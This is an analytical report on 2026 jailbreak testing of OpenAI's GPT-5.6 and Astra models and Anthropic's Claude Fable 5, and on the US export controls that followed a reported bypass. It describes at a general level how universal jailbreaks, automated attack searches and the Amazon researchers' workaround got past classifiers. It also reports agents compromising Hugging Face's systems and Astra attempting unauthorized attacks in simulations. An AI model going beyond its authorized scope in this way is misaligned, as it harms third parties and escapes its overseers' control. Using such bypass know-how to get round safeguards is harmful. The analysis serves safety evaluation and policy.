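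These are reasonable grounds for thinking that a jailbreak of GPT-5.5 would not have been a catastrophe, but they don't justify skipping the check. The first attack took six hours, so a corrected version and a second attempt should have taken OpenAI days, not months, unless the configuration issue was much harder to fix than it sounds. OpenAI may have had a good reason not to wait, but it hasn't given one. Thezvi's estimate is a guess too, and the patch may have been better than he expected. A short retest would have helped settle which of them was right.

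No later retest of GPT-5.5's final safeguards is publicly known, though AISI may have done one without publishing it. Government testers attacked the safeguards of the next model, GPT-5.6, and found a universal jailbreak in every round. OpenAI had changed the system again by then, so those results can't show whether the April fix worked.

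## GPT-5.6: released after every round of government testing found a universal jailbreak

OpenAI let AISI retest GPT-5.6's safeguards after changing them, which AISI had not had the chance to do with GPT-5.5. Over several rounds, AISI attacked the safeguards and OpenAI changed them in response. AISI found a universal jailbreak in every round. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July 2026 and disclosed the result the same day.

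GPT-5.6 is a family of three models: Sol, the most capable; Terra, which is cheaper; and Luna, the cheapest and fastest. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company treats all three as "High" risk in hacking and in biology and chemistry, one level below "Critical", the top of its scale. At that level OpenAI relies on safeguards to keep the risk acceptable, so the AISI results are directly relevant to whether it should have released the models.

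### What the government testers found

As with ChatGPT agent, AISI's testers could read OpenAI's policy and the monitor's reasoning. They also saw the classifiers' verdicts in real time.

The universal jailbreaks that OpenAI reports were all for hacking. Some kept working through long agentic tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them. AISI often needed only hours to develop one. Jailbreaking didn't seem to lower the model's scores on public hacking benchmarks. OpenAI doesn't say whether AISI also attacked the biological safeguards.

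By launch OpenAI had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the particular jailbreaks AISI had reported. AISI expected more red-teaming to find similar ones, and OpenAI included that forecast in its system card. OpenAI was less forthcoming in the card's opening list of the six most important things to know, which mentions that outside testers looked for gaps but not that AISI found a universal jailbreak in every round of testing.

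OpenAI also leaves out how many rounds there were and how long AISI took in each. Those figures would show whether the repairs were working. If AISI needed two hours in the first round and forty in the last, the safeguards had become much harder to break, even though AISI broke them both times. The phrase "often within hours" could describe that improvement or no improvement.

### Four private teams and 80 years of computing

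Four private red-teaming organizations began testing on 3 June, just over five weeks before the release. They had worked on earlier OpenAI launches and knew its policies and defences. OpenAI gave them a test connection that behaved like the real product and showed them the monitor's reasoning and live classifier verdicts. An attack counted as universal if it produced forbidden output on several examples. OpenAI then tried the candidate attacks on longer hacking benchmarks, because it most wanted to block attacks that keep working throughout a long task.

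OpenAI reports that it mitigated everything these four teams found before launch. It doesn't say how many of the findings were universal jailbreaks. Its statement about the AISI jailbreaks is a little weaker, since a company can work to mitigate a jailbreak without fully mitigating it.

OpenAI also searched for universal jailbreaks automatically. The search used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, of computing on one Nvidia A100 chip. Its techniques included reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to attack by getting rewards for success. OpenAI then measured how many tasks Sol could complete using the best jailbreak from the search on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark on which the model may make hundreds of tool calls, such as running a command.

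| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak | 83.6% |
| Best automated jailbreak, blocking switched off | 83.0% |
| Same jailbreak against the early safeguards | 10.0% |
| Same jailbreak after further mitigations | 0% |

The first two rows show that the jailbreak barely reduced the model's abilities. The early safeguards blocked most of what the model could otherwise have done, and the later ones blocked all of it.

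This 0 per cent applies to one attack, which OpenAI had studied and used to guide the repairs. The last row is therefore a regression test and doesn't show how well the repaired safeguards stop other attacks. The search found the best jailbreak against the old safeguards, and once OpenAI had blocked it, some other jailbreak became the best. To learn how well that one works, OpenAI would have to repeat the search against the repaired system and run the new best jailbreak on CyberGym. It may have done this, since it planned to keep the automated search running after launch, but the card has no such figure.

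AISI's later rounds come closest to that repeat search, because AISI was attacking a system that OpenAI had already changed in response to earlier attacks. AISI still found a universal jailbreak in each round, which is better evidence about the whole class of universal jailbreaks than the 0 per cent figure is.

A large number of GPU-hours shows that a company tried hard to find jailbreaks, but outsiders can't tell from it how many are left to find. Within hours, people at AISI found universal jailbreaks that OpenAI's search had evidently either missed or found without OpenAI then blocking them. OpenAI doesn't say which effort came first, so AISI may have found some of them before OpenAI's search.

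### The argument from many steps

OpenAI still says it worries less about narrow jailbreaks because serious cyberattacks take many turns. It argues that if each turn needs its own jailbreak, the model's work gets worse and the attacker's costs grow exponentially.

The arithmetic partly supports this. If each bypass works 90 per cent of the time, about 0.5 per cent of 50-turn attacks succeed, and fewer than one in a billion 200-turn attacks do.

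A monitor can miss nearly everything a jailbroken model does and still stop most long attacks, as OpenAI's own CyberGym result illustrates. If a task takes 200 tool calls, the safeguards check each one, and a single block ends the task, then blocking about one call in a hundred would be enough to cut the success rate from 83 to 10 per cent.

But the calculation assumes that a block sends the attacker back to the beginning. In the 50-turn example, an attacker who has to start over after each block needs about 1,930 turns in total and is blocked about 190 times. If he can rephrase the blocked request and carry on, he needs about 56 turns and is blocked five or six times. The number of turns then no longer grows exponentially with the length of the attack, and the public's protection depends mainly on whether OpenAI notices the blocks and restricts the account before he finishes.

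The calculation also assumes that the turns are independent, and a universal jailbreak violates that assumption. Suppose a technique fails completely in 10 per cent of sessions but works from start to finish in the other 90 per cent. The average success rate per turn is still 90 per cent, but 90 per cent of attacks now succeed, compared with 0.5 per cent when the turns were independent. In practice a universal jailbreak will fall somewhere between these extremes, since it may occasionally fail in the middle of a task. At 99 per cent reliability per turn, an attacker would get through 50 turns about 60 per cent of the time.

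The jailbreaks that AISI found were apparently among the more dangerous ones, because some of them allowed the model to complete long agentic tasks. The argument from many steps is a good reason for OpenAI to focus on universal jailbreaks and leave many narrow ones unfixed, but it doesn't make the universal ones that AISI kept finding any less worrying.

### The rest of OpenAI's case for release

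OpenAI points out that real attackers lack the testers' inside access. That surely slows them down, though OpenAI doesn't estimate by how much. If the access made AISI ten times faster, a jailbreak that took AISI five hours would take an equally skilled outsider 50 hours. That would deter a casual attacker, but a criminal group could easily spend that long on it.

OpenAI also made its safeguards stricter, and Sol's block roughly ten times more potentially harmful cyber activity than those of earlier models. Part of the improvement comes from a new kind of classifier on Sol and Terra that monitors the model's internal activity while it writes. If the pattern looks dangerous, the system pauses the reply while a separate check examines the content, then either resumes or ends it. OpenAI accepted that the stricter blocking would annoy some legitimate users, and let them retry a blocked request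 on a less capable model.

The tenfold figure is hard to interpret without a false-positive rate. OpenAI does report that the whole monitoring system catches 94.8 per cent of biology cases and 80.6 per cent of hacking cases in a deliberately difficult set of examples. A competent attacker looks for wording that the system misses and keeps using it, so the many turns an attack takes may not make detection much more likely.

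The model itself became slightly more permissive in biology as the outer layers became stricter. Without the monitors, Sol gave safe responses to 94.3 per cent of the most severe biological test requests, down from 95.8 per cent for GPT-5.5, and it was much less likely to refuse harmless ones. This is a reasonable trade if the outer layers block the additional unsafe responses.

OpenAI reserves the most sensitive capabilities for vetted users through its trusted access programmes. In a later test that OpenAI published, Sol completed 5 per cent of requests to create a proof-of-concept exploit (working code that demonstrates a security flaw) under its normal safeguards, and 90 per cent under the settings for trusted defenders. But trusted access isn't really a separate barrier to someone with a universal jailbreak, because the same monitor is used to stop criminals and to keep ordinary users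 from the reserved capabilities. AISI used its jailbreaks to get help with vulnerability discovery and exploit development, which are much of what the programmes reserve for vetted users.

Account enforcement is more independent, because it is based on a user's behaviour over time. Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can, but don't have to, attach an identifier to each of their users, which lets OpenAI act against one person without cutting off everyone else. OpenAI doesn't report how AISI's finished jailbreaks fared against account enforcement, which would have been worth testing.

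I would put more weight on the model's limits than on any of these defences.

In OpenAI's tests, Sol and Terra could find vulnerabilities and build parts of an exploit, but could not carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target by themselves. OpenAI names three catastrophes it wants to prevent: an intrusion into industrial control systems, a flaw in widely used software that lets an attack spread by itself, and a multibillion-dollar bank break-in. It thinks the groups that might attempt these still lack skills, money and equipment that GPT-5.6 does not necessarily supply. If that is right, a jailbroken Sol would be a serious nuisance but probably would not cause a catastrophe.

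The same reasoning is weaker for another danger on OpenAI's list, moderately skilled people attacking large numbers of poorly defended targets. Sol's failures against hardened systems are little evidence that a small business with an unpatched server would be safe.

OpenAI also argues that broad access helps defenders. In its tests, the models were better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, though OpenAI warns that this advantage may shrink as models improve. Delaying the release would have postponed a real benefit to defenders.

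### Who decided, and by what standard

OpenAI decided that the safeguards were good enough for general release after its internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation. AISI supplied evidence but had no vote. The group and the company both relied on an internal report that OpenAI has published only in summary, partly because the full version contains information that could help attackers.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The card sets no numerical threshold for this, such as a minimum time to find a universal jailbreak, so the safeguards don't automatically fail the standard when AISI finds one.

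OpenAI says in the card that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, so it aims to ensure that an attacker would have to spend "considerable time and effort" to discover one. It could hardly have set the stricter requirement that AISI find none. Given AISI's record against other systems, that rule might have kept every leading model off the market.

By that measure, the safeguards look like a failure because AISI often found jailbreaks in hours, unless its inside access accounts for most of that speed. OpenAI could have tested this by asking a comparable team to attack the ordinary product without the extra information. If that team had needed several weeks, OpenAI's case would have been much stronger. The decision to release is defensible because of what GPT-5.6 couldn't do, but the tests OpenAI published only weakly support its claim that the safeguards were sufficient.

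### Why OpenAI delayed parts of Astra

Two months later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, after delaying parts of its development and release for several weeks. OpenAI gave reasons for the delay other than AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6.

One was Astra's skill at hacking. OpenAI had warned that the model might reach the Critical level, and in the same notice had promised to give outside testers recommended security controls for their riskier work. By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that the model did reach that level. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can invent and carry out a complete new attack on hardened targets when given a general goal. In expert-led tests, Astra took over a computer when a hardened browser opened a web file, and it went from an ordinary user account to full control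 of a hardened operating system.

The other reason was the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a hacking evaluation. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks to improve network isolation, monitoring and alignment training. It held back certain larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted a large one on 28 August.

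A Critical rating measures what a model can do, and in the Hugging Face incident the agents went out of bounds without a malicious user jailbreaking them, so neither was a case of a red team defeating safeguards. OpenAI did strengthen its defences against jailbreaks during the delay, and its experience with AISI may have influenced how. But it doesn't list AISI's successful jailbreaks among its reasons for the delay, and it hasn't reported delaying GPT-5.6 because of them. The two releases suggest that a jump in capability or harm to a real company can delay an OpenAI model, but that repeated universal jailbreaks didn't delay GPT-5.6.

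### How Astra's safeguards did

OpenAI worked harder on the model itself for Astra than it had for GPT-5.6, where it concentrated on the layers of safeguards around the model. The headline result looks excellent. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On one set of high-risk biology requests, Astra refused 97.3 per cent and Sol 5.8 per cent.

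These comparisons somewhat overstate Astra's improvement. Other AI models had written the test prompts specifically to beat earlier GPT models, as OpenAI explains in the Astra card, so Sol was bound to do badly. OpenAI sensibly drew half the prompts from an attacker whose work it had not used to train Astra. Astra also did better than its predecessors against attackers that adapt over several turns, so much of the improvement is probably real.

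OpenAI also tested the complete system. Old cyber jailbreaks and systematic variations on known attacks no longer produced a qualifying exploit on ExploitBench, a benchmark for writing exploits. But searches for new methods found more jailbreaks that got the system to help develop exploits. OpenAI put mitigations in place and was still testing them against new attacks when it published the card. OpenAI's release-day summary, *Safety overview* (2026), mentions the new rounds of automated attacks only as a way "to validate our improvements".

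The automated work used at least 200,000 GPU-hours. That figure covers only one portion of the testing and leaves out the computing that the attacking models used, so it doesn't show a decrease from the 700,000 GPU-hours used on GPT-5.6.

Four private organizations also attacked Astra, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. An attack qualified only if it got the model to help with a range of forbidden tasks and left its abilities largely intact. This is a better result than OpenAI reported for GPT-5.6, but the Astra teams may have had less access. The GPT-5.6 teams could read the monitor's reasoning, while OpenAI mentions only that the Astra teams were told which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request.

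SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, tested the biological safeguards with both harmful and harmless requests. Astra refused 82.9 per cent of the harmful ones, up from 66.2 per cent for Sol, but it also refused 4.7 per cent of the harmless ones, up from 1 per cent.

The safeguards section of the Astra card contains no test by AISI, whose attacks had done the most damage to GPT-5.6. Before Astra's release, AISI instead tested whether the model would attack targets that nobody had authorized, as described in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). AISI switched off the cyber classifiers to see what Astra would attempt without them, and Astra attempted unauthorized attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5.

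AISI also turned the safeguards off for a later test of Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on a simulated company network with no planted way in. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that both models succeeded. The result shows that a working universal jailbreak for either model would be far more useful to a criminal than one for GPT-5.6, though it doesn't show how hard either model is to jailbreak.

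### Weaker resistance in GPT-6.2

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. It covers GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol, both of which OpenAI rates Critical for hacking. Jailbreak resistance had got worse in some respects, and OpenAI responded by adjusting where the models refuse high-risk requests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, gave OpenAI credit for reporting this plainly and judged that the change had partly mitigated the problem. (He is the blogger who writes as thezvi.)

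SecureBio found a related weakness before the release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test of an early variant with the biological classifiers switched off. Testers asked for help with evading screening, presumably the checks meant to catch orders for dangerous biological material. The model rarely refused, although earlier models had refused under the same condition. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated versions on 6 November. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every request in the test.

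Variants with the full production safeguards had refused all along, so an ordinary user would probably never have noticed the fault. SecureBio found the fault only because OpenAI let it test the layers separately. The perfect score afterwards came from the same requests that had exposed the fault, so a new set would better test whether OpenAI had fixed the refusal training in general.

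## Claude Fable 5: the jailbreak report that took a model offline

The US government responded far more severely to a jailbreak of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 than anyone did to the universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's release, the Commerce Department put export controls on it, and Anthropic shut it off for all users worldwide. According to Anthropic, the jailbreak had only got the model to do routine security work that weaker models could also do. The controls lasted 18 days and ended after Anthropic had blocked the technique and promised the government earlier access to its models.

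### The launch and AISI's partial jailbreak

Fable 5 is the same model as Claude Mythos 5, with stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organizations that defend important software, and released Fable 5 to everyone else. When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, the system notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

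A lot depended on those classifiers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before launch. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that its own staff, the US government, AISI and private firms had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak.

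On launch day, AISI's red-team lead, Xander Davies, wrote on X that his team had made "substantial progress" toward one. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) quotes his post. Within a few hours, the testers had a jailbreak that drew malicious answers to single questions. After two more days, the jailbreak sometimes got the model through several steps of a malicious task that involved using tools. AISI must have done this work before the release, since Davies described it on launch day.

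SiliconANGLE reported that AISI's jailbreak was believed to have prompted the government's order, but also that the Wall Street Journal had traced the order to a report from Amazon. Anthropic has since confirmed that Amazon's report prompted the order.

### What Amazon's researchers found

Amazon researchers tested Fable 5 in launch week and wrote a paper describing a way past its safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and supplies much of its computing. Anthropic showed the paper privately to Katie Moussouris, the founder of a security company, who has given the best outside description of it.

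In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris explains that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review this code for security problems. It did fix the code when the researchers asked, and they took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test the repairs. Moussouris told the Washington Examiner, in *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026), that someone could turn such scripts into proof-of-concept code, and that the researchers' paper discussed no new flaws in real software.

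Moussouris, whom Anthropic chose as a reader, had spent years arguing against broad export controls on security tools. She also has ties to the government, as a member of a Commerce Department advisory committee. Anthropic's later account is slightly less favorable to its safeguards than hers, because it includes one case in which Fable 5 itself produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic then tried other models on the same material. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. Producing the exploit demonstration was easier, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could do it, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

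This is good evidence that Amazon's results gave an attacker nothing new, but weaker evidence about what else the technique could unlock. Publicly known flaws and flaws planted for a test are often easy to find, so weaker models might match Fable 5 on them even if the technique could also unlock skills that only Fable 5 has. To check, someone would have to use the technique on code with flaws that only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it doesn't describe such a test.

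### From a phone call to an export control

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the report reached the government, based on two unnamed people familiar with Amazon. They said Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak promptly. According to them, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on Thursday 11 June during a call about something else, and the officials urged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading company's models. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, so it is unclear whether Amazon tested it on its own initiative.

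An official told Axios, for *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, that the administration had talked to Anthropic for hours early that Friday, trying to get it to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. The accounts are hard to reconcile unless nobody had used that phrase in the earlier talks.

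At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that required it, effective immediately, to get a licence before letting any foreign national use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, because export rules can treat giving them controlled technology there as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it took both models offline for everyone by about 10 p.m.

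Lutnick didn't mention the jailbreak in his letter, as Gizmodo noted. He cited a risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models. Reuters reported in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) that this was the first time the department had used its power over emerging technologies. The evidence that the jailbreak prompted the order is still strong, because Anthropic and the administration's defenders agree that it did.

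### Did Anthropic refuse to fix it?

The next day David Sacks, co-chair of the President's council of science advisers, published the administration's side on X. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarizes his post, which said that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that he had declined. Sacks said they then imposed the controls "reluctantly" and would lift them once Anthropic fixed the problem. He presented this as what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government, and did not claim to have been on the calls.

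Anthropic's public statement is compatible with much of his account. The company called the finding a narrow potential jailbreak, said the government had given it only verbal evidence, and argued that such a finding should not lead to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It evidently declined to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. It is less clear whether it refused to fix the bypass. If it had only 90 minutes, it could not have trained and tested a new classifier, though it might have offered a cruder temporary block or promised a fix within days. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it as isolated.

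Several of the claims about that week have no named witness behind them:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Amazon's researchers wrote the report that prompted the order | Anthropic, on the record; Amazon won't discuss it |
| The order covered all foreign nationals | Lutnick's letter, which Bloomberg published |
| Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak | Unnamed people familiar with Amazon |
| At least five other companies also called officials | Unnamed sources |
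| Officials first spent hours asking Anthropic to act | Unnamed officials |
| Anthropic got 90 minutes and no details of the threat | Unnamed source at Anthropic |
| Amodei declined to fix or withdraw the model | Sacks, second-hand |
| The government had approved the release beforehand | Unnamed person close to Anthropic |
| A China-linked group had gained access | Unnamed source; Anthropic says the White House didn't raise this when they discussed the jailbreak |

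The claim about the five companies matters more than most because several independent bypasses would be more serious than one. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* goes further than Axios, reporting that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak, and Moussouris's description of the Amazon paper mentions nothing close to full access.

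Still, Sacks had a reasonable argument. He thought that a way to operate a cyberweapon was serious almost by definition, and that Anthropic had lobbied the government to regulate Mythos as one. An official who believed Anthropic's warnings about Mythos, and then heard from a trusted company that its safeguards had failed, had cause for alarm. But the argument assumes that anyone who gets past the classifiers once can use every capability they block.

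### The safety margin

Anthropic bases its main reply on the wide safety margin it gave Fable 5, which consists of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block as a precaution.

Suppose a classifier scores each request for danger from 0 to 100, and harmful requests score 80 or more. A developer that trusted its classifier completely would block requests scoring 80 or above. A more cautious developer might block from 50, leaving a 30-point margin. If an attacker then finds a disguise that lowers every score by 20 points, a harmless request for a code review falls from 60 to 40 and gets through, while a request for ransomware falls from 90 to 70 and is still blocked. The attacker has bypassed the safeguard, but only for harmless requests.

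Real classifiers are less consistent. A disguise that lowers one score by 20 points may lower another by 60, and then the margin doesn't help. Testers have to find out case by case where a particular bypass leads.

A wide margin also produces more jailbreaks, because a red team can report a bypass whenever it gets an answer to a harmless request that the classifier normally blocks. If Anthropic had allowed Fable 5 to review ordinary code for security flaws, the model would have answered the Amazon researchers' first question, and they would have had no bypass to report.

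In July Anthropic published a list of what the classifiers should block, which sorts cybersecurity requests into prohibited, high-risk, low-risk and benign. Most of what Amazon's researchers obtained fits Anthropic's description of a minor finding. Anthropic classes fixing simple flaws as benign and finding flaws that other models can already find as low-risk, the group that overlaps most with the safety margin.

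The exploit demonstration doesn't fit so well. Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk and means to block it, because an exploit is closer to an attack than a bug report is. Defenders do write small demonstrations to check that a repair works, and if eight other models could write this one, it probably did no harm. Still, by Anthropic's own list, the demonstration appears to have gone beyond the margin, so "routine defensive cybersecurity work" is a slightly generous description.

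AISI's jailbreak is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's account than Amazon's. Davies had said that it produced malicious answers and malicious steps with tools. Anthropic wrote on 12 June that every jailbreak disclosed to it had produced either benign responses or minor findings, and on 30 June that those reported so far were minor. It doesn't explain the difference. AISI's tasks may have been simple enough for weaker models to do, in which case the attacker would have gained little. Judging by the published descriptions, AISI's result raised more concern about the safeguards than Amazon's did, and it had been public for three days before the order.

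### The security researchers' letter

Many cybersecurity professionals thought the order would do more harm than the jailbreak. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organized an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported more than 40 signatories on the evening of Sunday 14 June, including Joe Levy, who runs the security company Sophos, and the computer scientist Paul Vixie, and the number soon passed 100.

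SC Media reported their argument that the bypass had only enabled secure code review, which they did not regard as an offensive capability, and that GPT-5.5, Kimi and Anthropic's own smaller models offered something similar. In their view, taking the model away therefore deprived defenders of a useful tool while barely hindering attackers.

The letter is weaker evidence about the Amazon paper than the number of signatories suggests. Moussouris, who signed it, wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the paper and that her colleagues had not. The signatories also called Mythos-class models "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, which contradicts what Anthropic says about Mythos 5. But they were well placed to judge what their own work would lose, and they didn't need to read the paper to do so.

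### The settlement

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had stalled by Tuesday. According to press accounts, officials wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build. Fortune (2026) later carried a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick while Amodei kept a low profile to reduce friction.

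On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Fable 5 stayed under the controls. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but Lutnick knew who would be using it. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the technique in the Amazon report. The company reports that the classifier does so in over 99 per cent of cases, and that the few answers that might get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. Like OpenAI's regression tests, this result applies to one known technique. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but Anthropic doesn't say how many more.

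When the new classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 sends it to Opus 4.8, which in Anthropic's comparison could find the same flaws and write the same exploit demonstration. Someone who repeats Amazon's experiment today might therefore get much the same help, unless Opus's own safeguards stop them. The classifier makes the public safer only if the technique could have gotten Fable 5 to do something that Opus 4.8 can't. Anthropic maintains that it didn't, and if that's right, the classifier did more to settle the dispute than to reduce the danger.

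Moussouris made a related complaint in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, arguing that defenders debug code every day and that most organizations that need help with it will never qualify for Mythos. In June she had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that trying would only make the model worse for defence. If the 99 per cent figure holds up, she was wrong that it couldn't be fixed, but Anthropic concedes much of her second prediction.

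Researchers from CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic reports that they agreed both were "extraordinarily strong", but it publishes no results from these tests. If Anthropic's summary is accurate, it undermines the government's case more than it supports the repair, because it means the department's own experts thought well of the safeguards in place on 12 June.

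The rest of the settlement concerned future models. Anthropic promised to:

- give designated government partners early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release
- tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and share the new safeguards it builds in response
- provide staff and computing power for government testing and research

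It also started working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for rating jailbreaks, and opened a channel for outsiders to report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.

The government promised much less. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. He set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal.

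### Did the response fit the finding?

A short suspension might have been justified. On the Friday, officials had little time to judge a warning from a credible company about a model whose maker had called its abilities dangerous. If the technique had given users access to everything Mythos 5 can do, a weekend of public access could have been harmful. Officials could reasonably have asked Anthropic to pause Fable 5 while CAISI repeated Amazon's experiment on that model and a few others, then tried the technique on harder code.

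Checking Anthropic's central claim should have taken days at most, since GPT-5.5 was already on the market. Yet Fable 5 stayed offline until July. S&P Global (2026) also reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress that officials had acted without an interagency review and that the law didn't require one.

Export controls were also poorly suited to this problem. Criminals of any nationality can use a jailbreak, but Lutnick's order applied only to foreign nationals. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, an American hacker could have kept using the jailbreak on Fable 5 while a German hospital lost access to the model. The order also covered Mythos 5, which already had fewer cyber safeguards and was available only to selected partners, so a bypass of Fable 5's classifiers was no reason to restrict it.

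The order makes more sense as a response to worries about who abroad could use the models. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that, after the government approved a list of Mythos users, Anthropic added about 50 organizations to it, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. According to the same report, the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, Amazon's report triggered the order but was only part of the reason for it.

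Politics may also have played a role. The administration had been fighting Anthropic for months over the military use of its models and had put the company on a national security blacklist. CyberScoop quotes Senator Mark Warner asking whether the controls reflected "objective national security concerns or something else". Sacks denied any connection with the earlier dispute, and no public evidence proves one.

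The legal basis was doubtful too. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, the rule Lutnick cited covers military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, but he applied it to nearly every foreigner. An export inside the United States also requires the release of a technology. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 never sees its code or its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The department could argue that a rival can use a model's answers to train a copy, but its own rules don't treat the possibility of extracting a technology as a release. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, before any court had ruled on the question.

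The government imposed no export controls on GPT-5.6, even though AISI repeatedly found universal jailbreaks for it, which is an awkward contrast with Fable 5. An administration official had told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they fell short of Mythos. That position is coherent, since a jailbreak is only as dangerous as the model behind it. By the same logic, officials should have asked what the Fable 5 jailbreak let people do, and the best available answer is that it let them do things eight weaker models could also do.

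Anthropic warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly all new releases, which is probably right given AISI's record against every system it has tested. The episode could also make red-teaming harder. Amazon's researchers told Anthropic promptly, as a developer would want. But if reporting a minor flaw can get a product pulled from the market, developers have a reason to let fewer people look for flaws, and testers who wish the developer well may keep quiet about what they find. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress similarly told Nolan he worried that AI companies would be less open with the government about future models.

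### What Anthropic relaxed later

Anthropic loosened the blocking a few months later. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* announces that Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities, which Fable 5 had refused to do when Amazon's researchers first asked. Requests to write exploits or carry out penetration tests still go to an Opus model. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can expect about 60 per cent fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards. Part of that drop comes from the rule change, so it doesn't show how much better the classifiers have become at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones.

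Two outside organizations tested the new safeguards, and the security company Gray Swan ran automated attacks on them. Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak in either Fable 5.1 or Fable 5. This is a more limited assurance than its June statement that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. "Critical" is the top level of Anthropic's new scale, so the new statement does not rule out a serious jailbreak one level down.

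## Scoring how serious a jailbreak is

Anthropic and US officials argued for much of June 2026 over how serious the Fable 5 jailbreak was, but they had no common severity scale. When the export controls ended, Anthropic announced that it had begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. In early July it published a fuller version, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) framework, which it still calls an early draft. The framework covers only hacking, so it doesn't apply to a jailbreak that gets a model to help with a biological weapon.

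### The four criteria

Anthropic proposes scoring each jailbreak on four criteria:

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools anyone can already get, including weaker AI models. The top score, 4, is for output that matches a human expert's work or greatly speeds experts up, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
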